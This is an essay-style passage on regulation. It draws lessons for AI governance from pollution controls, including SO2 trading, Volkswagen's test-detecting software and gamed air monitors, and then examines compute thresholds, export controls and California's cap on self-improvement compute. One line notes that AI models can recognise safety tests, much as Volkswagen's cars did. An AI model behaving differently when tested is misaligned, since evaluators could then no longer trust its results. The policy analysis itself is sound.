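- Sales of an exempt product do not follow the need for it, as when heating-oil sales responded too little to cold weather.
- Sales of a substitute rise soon after a rule begins. Kerosene and jet fuel are the examples from diesel, although an increase in flying would also raise sales of jet fuel.
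- Prices do not rise by as much as the cost of complying. Some firms may simply be efficient, but a whole industry selling too cheaply deserves an audit.
- Companies that owe a duty appear, trade briefly and vanish before anyone can collect.
- Regulated buyers report much cleaner supplies, while the producers' total output and methods stay the same.

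## Measuring pollution where it is released

A rule on emissions rewards every way of reducing them, but only if someone can measure the emissions reliably. American power stations have come closest to reliable measurement.

### The sulphur dioxide programme

Congress created the 1990 sulphur dioxide programme mainly to reduce acid rain. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes how it worked. The government gave power stations a limited number of permits, each allowing them to emit one ton of the gas. A station that emitted less than its permits allowed could sell the rest or save them for later, and one that emitted more had to buy extra. The programme began in 1995 with the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units. From 2000 it covered about 3,200 units, nearly all the fossil-fuelled ones in the continental United States.

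Emissions from power stations fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although the stations generated 25 per cent more electricity from coal. Emissions had fallen to 5.1 million tons by 2010 and were 96 per cent below their 1990 level by 2024, according to ERM's *Benchmarking Air Emissions of the 100 Largest Electric Power Producers* (2025).

The programme caused only part of the fall in emissions. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to cheaper rail freight, which had made it worthwhile to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest. Later rules and changes in the power industry also contributed. Still, Schmalensee and Stavins report that the programme cost at least 15 per cent less, and perhaps 90 per cent less, than rules prescribing how each power station cut its emissions would have.

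All of this depended on instruments in the chimneys that measure the concentration of sulphur dioxide and the flow of gas. Multiplying the two gives the amount released, which stations have to report for every hour they run, including start-ups and breakdowns. Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte (2006), in *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program*, explain how the EPA, where all three worked, tried to ensure these figures were accurate.

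A station must fill any gap in its monitoring data with a substitute figure, and the less reliable the monitor has been, the higher that figure is. A station that neglects its monitor therefore reports more than it emits and pays for the extra permits. The EPA also looks for odd patterns, such as a mismatch between the heat from a station's fuel and the electricity it generates, and audits some stations at random.

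Monitors also became more accurate because the agency required it. The original rules required instruments that measure gas flow to come within 15 per cent of a reference measurement, and within 10 per cent from 2000. The average discrepancy in 2000 was 3.3 per cent, although many commenters on the proposal had thought the 10 per cent standard was impossible to meet.

The monitoring equipment cost almost $1 million per chimney around that time. For a large coal-fired unit that emits 20,000 tons a year, that is about $5 for each ton measured over ten years. For a unit that emits only 25 tons a year, it is about $4,000 a ton, when a permit for a ton cost about $300 in 2004. The EPA therefore lets oil and gas units with emissions that low use standard emission rates, which it deliberately sets too high. Larger oil and gas units can calculate their sulphur dioxide emissions from the fuel they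 burn. Coal varies too much for this to be accurate, so coal-fired units need the monitors. Even the best-known example of regulation at the chimney relies on fuel records where they are accurate enough.

A station that emits more than its permits allow automatically owes $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and has to make up the excess the following year. The EPA sends a letter and generally doesn't need to go to court. In 2004, the owners of four of the 3,391 units exceeded their permits by a total of 465 tons. They paid about $1.4 million, roughly ten times what the missing permits would have cost.

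Schakenbach and colleagues report a compliance rate above 99 per cent, and the EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023) gives 100 per cent for 2021. A station with high emissions can comply by buying permits, so these figures are less remarkable than they sound. They also mean little unless the readings are right, and the stations take the readings themselves and choose and pay the people who test the monitors. To limit the conflict of interest, the EPA requires advance notice of tests so that officials can watch, and someone at the company has to certify the data under threat of fines or prison. These safeguards seem to have been enough, though much of the evidence comes from the agency that ran the programme.

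Regulating the gas itself had a benefit Congress had not expected. Sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that damage people's health, and the evidence for this grew quickly after 1990. The estimates that Schmalensee and Stavins collect put the programme's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and its costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95 per cent of the benefits are to human health. Lakes and forests, which Congress had wanted to protect, have recovered much more slowly than people hoped.

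### Tall chimneys

Much of the acid rain resulted from earlier regulation. In the 1970s the United States set limits on the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the local air. Power companies responded by building more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet high. The wind carried the gas away, so the air nearby met the standard, but the pollution fell as acid rain, snow or particles tens or hundreds of miles away.

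Suppose a power station emits 100 tons a day, and 30 of them affect the air around the local monitors. A taller chimney reduces those 30 tons to 5. The monitors show an improvement of more than 80 per cent, although the station still emits 100 tons a day.

The local limits were well designed in one way, because pollution harms the people who breathe it, wherever it comes from. But the monitors covered only part of the area that each station polluted. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by counting fake nudes only on the largest social networks, since the count would fall if people posted them elsewhere instead.

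The 1990 programme measured sulphur dioxide inside the chimney, so building a taller one no longer helped a station comply. But a ton does more damage upwind of a city than upwind of a desert, and a permit allowed a station to emit a ton in either place. Some permits moved from western stations to eastern ones with more people nearby. Schmalensee and Stavins report that trading did not create significant pollution hot spots, but they also cite research suggesting that permits weighted by the damage in each place could have worked better.

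The market eventually collapsed, partly because it did not account for where the pollution went. The EPA planned to tighten the limit and keep trading between states, but North Carolina and others sued, because the Clean Air Act requires each state to stop its pollution from spoiling the air in other states. In 2008 a federal court struck down the plan for ignoring the connection between where pollution was released and where it ended up. The price of a permit fell from $315 to $115 that day. After the EPA replaced most interstate trading with separate limits for each state, permits sold for 56 cents at the 2012 auction.

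### Volkswagen's test software

Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer has to show that the car meets emission limits. The official test takes place in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. European governments wanted to know whether diesel cars were also clean in ordinary driving, and by 2013 evidence was growing that they were not. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, decided to look at diesels sold in America.

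Engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them along five Californian routes, which included motorways, city streets and mountain roads. They received about $69,000 for the project, according to a conference presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third stayed within the limit except on the mountain route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

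The two worst cars passed the official laboratory test, one with emissions at about half the limit and the other with even less. The engineers had checked all three cars for faults and found none. They had also started the road tests with warm engines, which should have kept emissions down, because cars usually emit more nitrogen oxides when started cold. One of the two averaged six times the limit on a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, but it met the limit on flat stretches in cruise control, so the equipment could work on the road.

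The results showed that a car could pass the official test and still pollute heavily, though Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that three cars were too few to say much about diesels in general. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that the two worst cars were both Volkswagens. The ICCT informed the federal and Californian regulators and alerted the manufacturer.

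Volkswagen installed software that recognised the official test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says that the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal driving, and that the company sold about 590,000 of them in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, or about $7,300 per car. It had already reached a separate multi-billion-dollar settlement.

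The official test measured the right quantity in the right place, the emissions from the exhaust, but the car's software could recognise when the car was being tested. The EPA began screening cars for such software in September 2015, and Europe introduced road tests in 2017. AI models that recognise safety tests create a similar problem.

Volkswagen was probably not the only offender. The ICCT later reviewed tests of European diesels from before road testing began. It found "suspicious" levels of nitrogen oxides in 77 to 100 per cent of tests and vehicle averages, depending on the comparison. This evidence is weaker than in the American case because the ICCT did not find the software, but inferred the likely use of illegal devices from high emissions.

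### Days without monitoring

American air monitors have a similar weakness, because many take a reading only once every six days, on a regular schedule. Anyone who knows the schedule can pollute less on that day and more on the other five. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used daily satellite data to find out whether this happened.

Air quality was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off. The gap came from temporary reductions in pollution on monitored days, and these were more common when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days. This suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions, though it doesn't prove that they intended to mislead anyone. The American Economic Association reports that the places with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood manufacturing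 or mining.

Suppose a town's pollution is 10 units on five days out of six and 7 on the sixth, the only day it is monitored. The true average is 9.5, but the official record shows 7. If the limit is 8, the town passes when it should fail. Taking the same number of readings on random days would give the right answer on average, as long as nobody could find out the dates in advance.

A local government that runs its own monitors can switch them off. Mu, Rubin and Zou examined whether monitors stopped working on days when local officials had forecast bad air, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*. One monitor in Jersey City took 33 per cent fewer readings on such days. They found clusters of monitors that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas, out of more than 1,300 monitors across the country. Most areas showed no such pattern, but those that did had an obvious incentive,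 because missing readings on bad days makes the average look better. The sulphur dioxide programme had removed that incentive by making gaps in the data expensive.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat in western India requires many industrial plants to have private auditors check their pollution. The plants used to choose and pay the auditors, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports.

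The experiment involved 473 plants. Some kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers then repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the limit, whatever the true figure. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The new arrangement made auditors 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution, although the limits and penalties had not changed.

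The plants were assigned to the two groups at random, so differences between the plants are unlikely to explain the result. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, though, because nearly all the changes began at the same time. A regulator who copied only the central fund, without the repeat measurements, might get a smaller improvement.

A central fund also doesn't prevent a firm or city from rewarding its auditor in other ways. In China, private companies operate the air monitors that the central government uses to judge cities, and the cities do not choose these companies. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) finds that cities nevertheless gave other contracts to businesses connected with the companies, and that pollution dropped around the time the contracts were signed. Rules on independence therefore need to cover all business between auditors and those they audit,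 including business through connected firms.

### A particulate market in Surat

Some of the same researchers then worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator on the world's first permit market for particulates, which covered plants in Surat, a large industrial city. In *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a market could succeed where the government had limited capacity to enforce its rules. The sample was 292 plants, according to *The Impact of an Emissions Trading Scheme on Economic Growth*, a summary by the research network J-PAL.

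The researchers chose at random which plants would join the market. Plants in the market had to hold permits for everything they emitted and could trade them with one another. The others stayed under the existing rules, which set the same limit for every plant. Both groups had to install continuous monitors, so the comparison shows the effect of adding a market to monitoring.

Greenstone and colleagues reported in a 2023 draft that plants in the permit market cut their emissions by 20 to 30 per cent compared with the other plants. Plants that could reduce pollution cheaply did so and sold their permits to plants facing higher costs. The Wire's *Pollution markets may hold promise but regulatory mechanisms remain crucial in India* reports that the cost of cutting pollution fell by more than 10 per cent.

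According to ThePrint, plants in the market held enough permits 99 per cent of the time, whereas only 66 per cent of plants outside it complied with the ordinary rules. This comparison slightly overstates the market's advantage, because plants in the market could comply by buying permits, while the others had to stay below a fixed limit. The fall in emissions is better evidence of the market's effect.

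Greenstone told Think Global Health that once the permit market in Surat began, "Suddenly, everyone's monitors started working." Installing a monitor gives a plant no reason to maintain it, and a plant that expects a fine may prefer a broken one. In Surat, as in the American programme, a plant needed reliable readings to avoid buying more permits than necessary.

In a summary, Greenstone and colleagues estimate that extending the market to all 906 plants in Surat that burn coal and other solid fuels would bring benefits worth at least 25 times the cost. It is less certain that other places could repeat the result. Abinaya Sekar, an air-quality researcher who praised the project, told Think Global Health that pollution regulators in several Indian states are severely short of staff. *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* reports that Gujarat has since begun a second market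 in Ahmedabad and that neighbouring Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide.

### Conditions for an outcome rule

A rule on outcomes can work if the regulator measures the outcome continuously or at random times. Continuous monitoring suits a few large sources, such as coal-fired power stations, because the equipment is expensive but each monitor covers a lot of pollution. Random checks are better for many small sources, but they have practical drawbacks. Schakenbach and colleagues warn that a plant may not be running when inspectors arrive, leaving them nothing to measure.

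Whoever takes the measurement also needs to be independent of the party being measured. If that is impractical, someone independent should repeat enough of the measurements to make lying risky. Independence at every step is not essential, since American power stations measure their own emissions, but they do so under unusually strict supervision. The Gujarat auditors had much less supervision under the old system, and most violations went unreported.

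Finally, the regulator has to trace the release to a party that can pay for it. A monitor inside a chimney shows whose pollution it is measuring. But measurements of CFC-11 in the atmosphere could not identify a factory, and fertiliser is hard to trace once the runoff from several farms has mixed.

The ability to pay matters more when checks are infrequent. If a firm cares only about money, it will comply when

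$$p \times \min(F, A) > g$$

where *p* is the chance that the regulator catches a violation, *F* is the fine, *A* is everything the firm owns and *g* is what it gains by cheating. The smaller of *F* and *A* appears in the formula because a firm can't pay more than it has.

With a working monitor in every chimney, the chance of catching a violation, *p*, is close to 1, so the American penalty only had to be higher than the price of a permit. If a firm gains $1 million by cheating and the regulator catches one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed $10 million to deter it. A firm that owns only $3 million can't pay that, so the regulator would have to catch more than one violation in three. This is a serious problem for outcome rules on AI, because a very small company can run a harmful app and close down before anyone collects the fine.

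## Rules on computing power

A very small company can run a harmful app, but it would struggle to train a leading AI model without anyone noticing. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 of these chips running for 90 days, in a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town.

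*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for governing AI through compute. Large-scale training is easy to detect, and governments can restrict who gets chips because chips are physical objects. Only a few firms make chips, and officials can count both the chips and the operations they perform. Data, algorithms and trained models lack these advantages because people can copy and share them freely.

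In the same paper, Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute rules can miss small, specialised models that are dangerous without using much compute, like the program that listed 40,000 toxins on a MacBook. They would leave small-scale computing alone and use compute controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs. They also warn that monitoring could expose private or commercial information and concentrate power. The 19 authors disagreed about which of the measures they describe would be desirable.

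Governments have used or proposed three main kinds of compute rule. Export controls limit who may buy chips. Cloud duties require firms that rent out computing power to identify their customers and keep records. Thresholds put duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set amount of compute. The three kinds have different weaknesses, and only export controls restrict access to compute.

### Export controls on chips

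The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Close allies could buy freely, adversaries could import effectively nothing, and most other countries could import 50,000 advanced chips before their buyers had to meet demanding security requirements. The Trump administration dropped these tiers in May 2025, but the United States still restricts exports of advanced chips.

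At the speed assumed above, 50,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. A country could therefore have trained a large model under the quota, though the quota would have limited how many it could train.

With so few manufacturers, large chip sales are hard to hide, so smugglers lie about the destination instead. A company in a country allowed to import the chips orders them, then ships them to a buyer who is barred from importing them. Fuel distributors used much the same trick to avoid diesel tax. Supervising the seller more closely helps only if the seller can find out where the chips end up.

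Chips are also much easier to smuggle than fuel. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) values an H100 chip at $30,000. At that price, the roughly 3,200 H100s needed for a run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days would be worth $96 million, and they would fit in 400 eight-chip servers. American prosecutors have brought criminal cases over chips bound for China. But a smuggler can buy through a new company with few assets, so fining that company does little to deter smuggling.

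Regulators could do better by treating chips like untaxed diesel, which is marked with red dye at a few upstream sites and checked further down the supply chain. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, among other measures. If inspectors could ask any registered owner to produce its chips, they would discover a missing batch even if the original paperwork was perfect. Without those inspections, the registry would contain only what the first buyer chose to report.

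A firm that can't buy chips may still be able to rent them legally in another country, unless the rules also cover rental. Chip controls also do little to limit the use of models that people have already downloaded, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

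Scarcity also gives developers a reason to use chips more efficiently. Bornstein and Bedi argue that the controls did this in China, where the developer DeepSeek matched leading models at a fraction of their cost. It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused, because developers have a financial reason to cut training costs even without them. Efficiency also has a different effect here than in pollution control. A power station that burns less coal emits less carbon, but a developer that trains the same model on a tenth of the chips complies with the controls without making the model any less capable.

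### Duties on cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that firms providing large-scale computing power should act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. These firms would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell regulators and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules. Banks already do similar work to prevent money laundering.

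Cloud providers hold much of the necessary information because they need it to bill customers. Heim and colleagues think a provider could usually tell whether a customer was training a large model or running one, and how much compute the job had used. It could not see what data went into the model, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. A provider is therefore well placed to report that someone has trained a very large model, but not to judge whether the model is safe.

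President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these requirements to American customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Developers could split training between computing providers to stay under reporting limits, as money launderers do with large deposits. If a developer divided a run of 10²⁶ operations equally between four providers, each would see only 2.5 × 10²⁵. Splitting a single stage of training is awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It is much easier to do the first stage with one provider and later stages with another, so a regulator would need to combine the providers' records to find the total.

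A bigger problem is that some leading developers own their data centres, and others have close ties to the firms that supply their computing power. Heim and colleagues name OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. They would also apply the duties to companies' internal use, so that a developer could not avoid them by being its own supplier. But a company that verifies its own research division, or its business partner, has much the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat whom the polluting plants chose and paid.

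Independent figures such as electricity use or chip purchases would help, but they are less precise than a chimney monitor. Suppose a developer reports a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under a threshold of 10²⁶. Its records show 50,000 chips in use for 90 days, which at the usual speed would mean about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer replies that its chips ran at little more than half that speed. This is quite possible, because chips often wait for data, and the regulator would need detailed logs to check the claim.

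### The arithmetic of a threshold

Laws usually express training compute in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. For an ordinary language model, a good estimate is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. The 6 comes from how training works. Applying a parameter to a token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

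Caputo reports that leading models in early 2025 used around 15 trillion tokens. With 400 billion parameters, a model trained on that much text uses

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is above the EU's threshold but below those in California and New York, which are ten times the EU's. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) sets out these thresholds. The thresholds in two American proposals, a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act and California's AB 1, also differ by a factor of ten.

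| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Signed in March 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Proposed |
| California's AB 1 | 10²⁵ | Introduced in December 2026 |

The estimate needs adjusting for some designs. A sparse model, such as DeepSeek's, uses only some of its parameters on each token. If a sparse model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, training it on the same 15 trillion tokens takes only 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below every threshold in the table, even though the model has more than twice as many parameters as the first model. The formula also leaves out later training, which California's law counts.

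Now suppose that better methods let a developer reach the ability of the 400-billion-parameter model with a quarter of the compute. The total falls to 9 × 10²⁴, and the EU threshold no longer catches it either. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the time until it drops below a threshold *T* is

$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln(C/T)}{\ln g}$$

An ability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁵ in a little over four years if the computing power it requires falls by a factor of three each year (*g* = 3), and in about two years if it falls by a factor of ten (*g* = 10).

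### Capability below the threshold

Those two rates are only illustrations, but models do become more efficient. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that abilities which once needed a data centre can now fit into small models that run on consumer hardware, so it would be unwise to assume that a dangerous ability will stay above a fixed threshold for long.

Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by having it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. In a hypothetical example, Ansari suggests that an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers straight away might need only 10²⁴ if the model uses more compute on each answer. The thresholds Ansari examines, including the EU's, don't count the compute that models use once they are running. Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that capabilities also increasingly depend on the software built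 around a model.

Thresholds leave out the compute used to answer users' queries, which over a year could equal the compute used to train one of the largest models. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a typical query to a model with half a trillion parameters takes 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. At 2.5 billion queries a day, their figure for OpenAI, that comes to about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, which they round up to 10²⁷.

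Another way to get below a threshold is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens, and the developer uses them to train a model with 30 billion parameters. Writing the text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in all. The total for the smaller model depends on what the law counts:

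| What the law counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the small model | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| The above, plus writing the text | 9.8 × 10²⁴ |
| The above, plus training the large model | 4.6 × 10²⁵ |

Only the broadest count puts the small model above the EU threshold. That count would be hard to apply if the two models belonged to different companies, since the second company might not know how much compute the first had used. Ansari also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on developers who fine-tune an existing model, reuse its components or expand it.

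One response is to regulate the running of models as well. Ansari rates 20 ways to do so and finds that 15 already have some technical basis in commercial products. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models. Most of the evidence comes from large commercial providers, not from people running downloaded models at home. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, since a second person checked only seven and agreed on five. Monitoring individual queries would also intrude on users' privacy far more than counting chips does.

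### Thresholds as a first filter

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that compute thresholds are short-sighted. In Ansari's summary, Hooker says that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and more compute does not always mean more risk. The spread of small, capable models and the possibility of distillation support much of this. Caputo adds that rules based on training scale will become less effective if developers find other ways to improve their models. This argument holds even if bigger training runs keep working, as long as they are no longer the main way to reach a dangerous ability.

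LawAI, a legal research institute, calls compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and suggests pairing them with tests of what models can do. Like other defenders of thresholds, it doesn't claim that compute measures danger. Regulators can't test every model, but developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before they start it. If crossing the threshold only means having to test a model and report on it, catching a harmless model does little damage, which makes compute a much better basis for these requirements than for a ban.

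When a compute threshold decides which models get tested, testing can correct only one kind of mistake. A harmless model that crosses the threshold can be released from further duties once tests show it is harmless, but a dangerous model below the threshold never gets tested. The EU partly addresses this by letting the European Commission place a model in the stricter category even if it used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Commission has to find out about the model some other way.

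The number of models above the compute thresholds has been manageable so far. Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, at or above 10²⁵ FLOP in June 2025, and Rijo reports that far fewer are above 10²⁶. The count is surely higher now, and it will keep rising as chips get cheaper. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more ordinary models, while models below it gain abilities that once needed a huge training run.

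In October 2026 David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft federal bill written by Anthropic that would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. He warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that the threshold was about a hundredth of the leading models' roughly 10²⁷ FLOP and could give better-funded laboratories an advantage (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

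A rough calculation supports Sacks's claim about cost. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, which many start-ups could afford, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million.

The right threshold depends on which danger the law is meant to address. Abilities nobody has seen before will probably appear first in the largest models, so a law aimed at them should raise its threshold as the largest models grow. A law aimed at a particular ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, should lower its threshold over time, even though it will then cover more firms, because a model with that ability is just as dangerous when it costs a tenth as much to train.

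The FRONTIER Act deals with the burden on small firms by adding tests of company size. Its basic duties start at 10²⁶ FLOP. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that fuller duties apply only to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. The top tier requires $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that roughly five companies fall in that tier. It also supports applying the basic duties regardless of revenue, because an earlier draft would have let a rich laboratory with no sales train frontier models without any duties. Such a laboratory would still avoid the fuller duties until its revenue passed $50 million, however much it spent.

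Under the same bill, a federal official could raise the thresholds by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Without that power, the official could exempt ordinary models as chips get cheaper, but could not cover smaller training runs that produce dangerous abilities. An earlier federal bill, from 2025, was even less flexible, because Congress would have to approve any new definition the energy secretary proposed, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* favors having Congress set a basic definition and an agency refine and update it. The agency would need the power to raise the threshold as chips get cheaper and to lower it as training methods improve.

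### Capping and trading compute

Bornstein and Bedi propose a permit market for the compute that companies use to run their models. The market is meant to cut emissions and let academics and smaller firms earn money from efficient methods, not to prevent misuse.

A government can hand out free compute permits in two common ways. It can base them on each company's past use, reducing the total over time, or on a benchmark for how much compute a unit of output should take. Suppose the benchmark is 10¹⁵ FLOP per query, and a company answers a billion queries at 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP each. It receives permits for 10²⁴ FLOP, uses four fifths of them and can sell the rest. But if its customers ask twice as many questions the next year, it receives twice as many permits. Like the limit on lead per gallon of petrol, the benchmark restricts the rate, so the total can still grow.

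Bornstein and Bedi report that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, but emissions from AI still rose because demand grew so fast. Permits based on past use would at least limit the total.

Compute is a poor proxy for pollution. The same computation produces far lower carbon dioxide emissions in a data centre that runs on hydroelectricity than in one that runs on coal, and a cap on compute gives a company no reason to switch to cleaner power. Bornstein and Bedi mention that governments can give extra permits to firms that use clean power, but a carbon price would reward both clean power and efficient computing without that adjustment.

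Trading would make even less sense as protection against dangerous models. Sulphur dioxide permits worked fairly well because a ton of the gas did roughly similar damage in many places. A unit of compute might be used to translate a menu or to help design a weapon, and in a market it would go to the highest bidder.

### California's SB 27

Most compute thresholds only determine who has duties. California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate how developers divide their compute. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that it would cap the share that the largest developers may devote to "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more capable successors. State senator Josh Becker, who introduced the bill on 7 December 2026, said it would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them.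 The legislature has yet to consider the bill.

Developers would publish monthly reports, and independent evaluators would verify them. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists the categories as reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. The state's emergency services office could set limits, require a minimum share for reducing risk, and make developers wait before using a new model internally to automate AI research. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. Focal News says the office would review the limits and the waiting period every quarter.

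The bill suits the harm it aims to prevent better than a training threshold does. If the danger is that AI research speeds up beyond human control, it may arise inside the developer before any customer uses the new model. The bill would also involve very few companies. In *RTFB*, a commentary that supports the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) says it could seriously slow AI progress, as its backers intend, and admits that a year earlier it would have seemed too risky to endorse.

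A cap on the share of compute used for self-improvement is weak because a developer can meet it without cutting that work. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 40 for self-improvement, 10 for safety and 50 for customers. If the state caps self-improvement at 30 per cent, the developer can cut that work to 30 units, or it can keep all 40 and add 34 units for customers, which brings the share just under 30 per cent. A company whose sales are growing quickly would add that compute anyway. The EPA's 1979 limit on average lead had the same weakness. Mowshowitz reports that the AI commentator known as Roon also has doubts about fractional caps but supports other parts of the bill.

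Quarterly reviews would let the state lower the percentage as developers grew. A limit on the total compute used for self-improvement would be more direct. Mowshowitz says the bill could lead to absolute limits on how far capabilities advance. However, a strict limit might help developers elsewhere catch up, including some with weaker safeguards.

Evaluators would also have to decide what each job was for. As with road diesel and heating oil, a job's label would be easy to misstate. The chips that serve customers can also run experiments, and research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and better at AI research. A developer near its limit would have an incentive to call that research safety work. Evaluators could check chip-hours from logs, but to check the label they would need to see the research itself and perhaps interview the researchers. Becker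 said the cost of independent evaluation was still being worked out.

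## Rules on training data

A rule on training data can be more selective than a compute rule, because it governs the text, images and records that go into a training run. A compute rule applies to a large run whatever the model learns from it.

The strictest data rules forbid some material altogether. The EU's AI Act bans companies from building facial-recognition databases by scraping people's pictures indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. The Illinois law on face scans requires only consent. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary covers the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites but not individual works, so a novelist can't use it to find out whether a developer used a particular book.

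Other rules require companies to delete data or the algorithms trained on it. California's Delete Act aims to let residents make data brokers delete their personal information with a single request. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum destroy algorithms trained on pictures it had obtained deceptively, a case that Curl and Rozenshtein cite. Both examples concern personal data that a company has already collected. Developers still largely decide for themselves whether to remove dangerous science from their data before training.

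### Privacy and copyright

For privacy harms like Clearview AI's scraping of photographs, a data rule applies where the damage occurs. The same is true of child abuse imagery in a training set, since possessing it is already a crime.

Enforcement often comes after the damage, though. A lawsuit against Clearview under the Illinois law and other states' privacy laws ended in a $50 million settlement, a few cents at most for each of the billions of photographs it collected.

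Copyright cases show how this works on a larger scale. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, federal judge William Alsup of California ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated books was not (Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025)). Fair use is the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement won approval in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills 2026).

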